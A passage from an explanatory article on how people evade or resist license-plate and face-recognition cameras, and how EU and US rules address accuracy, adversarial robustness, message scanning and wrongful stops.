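Resistance to Flock's cameras in 2026 has mostly been simpler. Anderson describes a man in Crystal, Minnesota, who blocks a camera's view with a sign on the end of a roof rake. Other people have sawn cameras down, painted them, driven into them and shot at them. A review by the American broadcaster NPR found vandalism in at least 36 states.

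Supporters of obfuscation see it as self-defence against a system they never agreed to and can't easily avoid. They can also point to misuse. Police officers have used Flock's cameras to stalk former partners, and a Texas sheriff's office used them to track a woman who may have had an abortion. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026) lists more than 200 incidents, including wrongful stops. *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (Yaacov, 2026) cites a British poll in which about 60 per cent of respondents saw face recognition as a step towards a surveillance state.

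Police leaders say that plate readers help them find stolen cars and missing people, and a preliminary study suggests that Flock's cameras may deter car theft. A wrap that hides a protester's car would also hide a kidnapper's. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, says that vandals are committing a felony and that people should take their concerns to their city council.

Self-defence best justifies hiding one's own face or car. It is a weaker reason to flood a system with false alarms, which may delay somebody else's urgent case, and it can't justify putting another driver's plate number into the records. The argument also depends heavily on whether people have another remedy. Langley has a point, because at least 100 cities have switched off plate readers or cancelled contracts, according to the campaign group DeFlock. But commuters who drive through several towns can vote only in the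 one where they live.

### Fewer cameras or more sensors?

Evasion could make surveillance so unreliable that cities give it up, or it could encourage them to collect more data. Ordinary misreadings have already led to more data collection in some places. The Institute for Justice found that officers sometimes enter several versions of one plate, partly to allow for the plate reader's mistakes. This helps them find the right car but also increases the chance of stopping the wrong one. If many drivers made their plates harder to read, police would have even more reason to enter several versions.

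Other ways of tracking cars, such as Flock's searches by bumper sticker and roof rack, existed before this year's patterned wraps. Police have also used Flock's cameras to look for people at least hundreds of times, with searches such as "person on skateboard", according to a report that Schneier quotes. Schneier points out that anyone with broad access to phone location data can work out who is travelling together without a camera.

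Open protest has had better results. Besides the cancelled contracts, Flock announced in August 2026 that it would recommend shorter storage times and cut off officers who appeared to misuse the system. These changes followed a public backlash, and nothing suggests that evasion had made the cameras less useful. This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of evasion, but it suggests that evasion alone is more likely to lead to looser matching and extra sensors, while political pressure sometimes gets cameras removed.

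### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, doctored components and adversarial examples. The article doesn't set the share of attacks a system must withstand.

This duty does not apply yet because an amending law postponed it. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification. For AI built into regulated products, the duty applies from 2 August 2028.

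The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to write detailed technical standards. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a provider who meets a published standard will be presumed to comply with the law. Much will therefore depend on whether the standards require testing with adaptive attacks and real cameras, or only a digital benchmark.

The Act's limits on live face recognition have applied since 2 February 2025. Police may use it in public places only to find particular victims or missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in certain serious crimes. National law has to allow the use, and a court or independent authority normally has to approve it first. These limits don't bind the British police, because Britain has left the EU, and they don't cover plate readers, which identify cars instead of bodies. Suppliers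 of live face recognition systems have another year before the robustness duty applies.

### The EU's rules on scanning messages

EU law normally protects the confidentiality of messages. In July 2026, the EU adopted a temporary exception that lets companies voluntarily scan messages for child sexual abuse, after an earlier version expired in April. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt from scanning.

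The European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) requires scanning technology to limit errors "to the maximum extent possible". A person must confirm any new picture or suspected grooming before the company reports it. The law does not expressly require this for a match with a known picture, although a forced collision would look exactly like such a match. It does require human oversight in general and a way for users to complain.

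Companies must also publish the number and rate of their false positives every year. The law doesn't specifically require them to report the number of misses or to test against deliberate evasion, so a company's report could look much the same before and after offenders learned to get past its scanner.

Negotiators are still arguing about a permanent law. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), at least nine governments want to let companies look for known pictures, new pictures and grooming. The European Parliament wants to allow searches only for known pictures, and only if the searches target specific users and are approved in advance. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that there was apparently talk of bypassing the Parliament's negotiating team.

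In late November, the draft still excluded encrypted messages. But *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked proposal from Ireland, which is chairing the governments' side, to remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists have urged the EU to drop indiscriminate scanning.

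The two sides had not agreed by 2 December, and they hope to finish on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary law will stay in force until 3 April 2028.

### American states and cities

American rules vary from place to place. San Francisco barred its own departments from using face recognition in 2019. A California law in force since 2016 requires operators of plate readers to keep their data secure and publish a policy that explains, among other things, how they will ensure accuracy and correct errors. People harmed by a violation can sue, but the law doesn't set a maximum error rate or require tests against deliberate attacks.

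A 2025 Virginia law deals more directly with wrongful stops by barring police from stopping a car solely because of a plate reader alert. The officer must first confirm that the plate or the vehicle matches the database entry, or have an independent reason for suspicion. This check would catch most misreadings, whether caused by dirt or a printed rim, but it wouldn't help a driver whose number was in the database by mistake.
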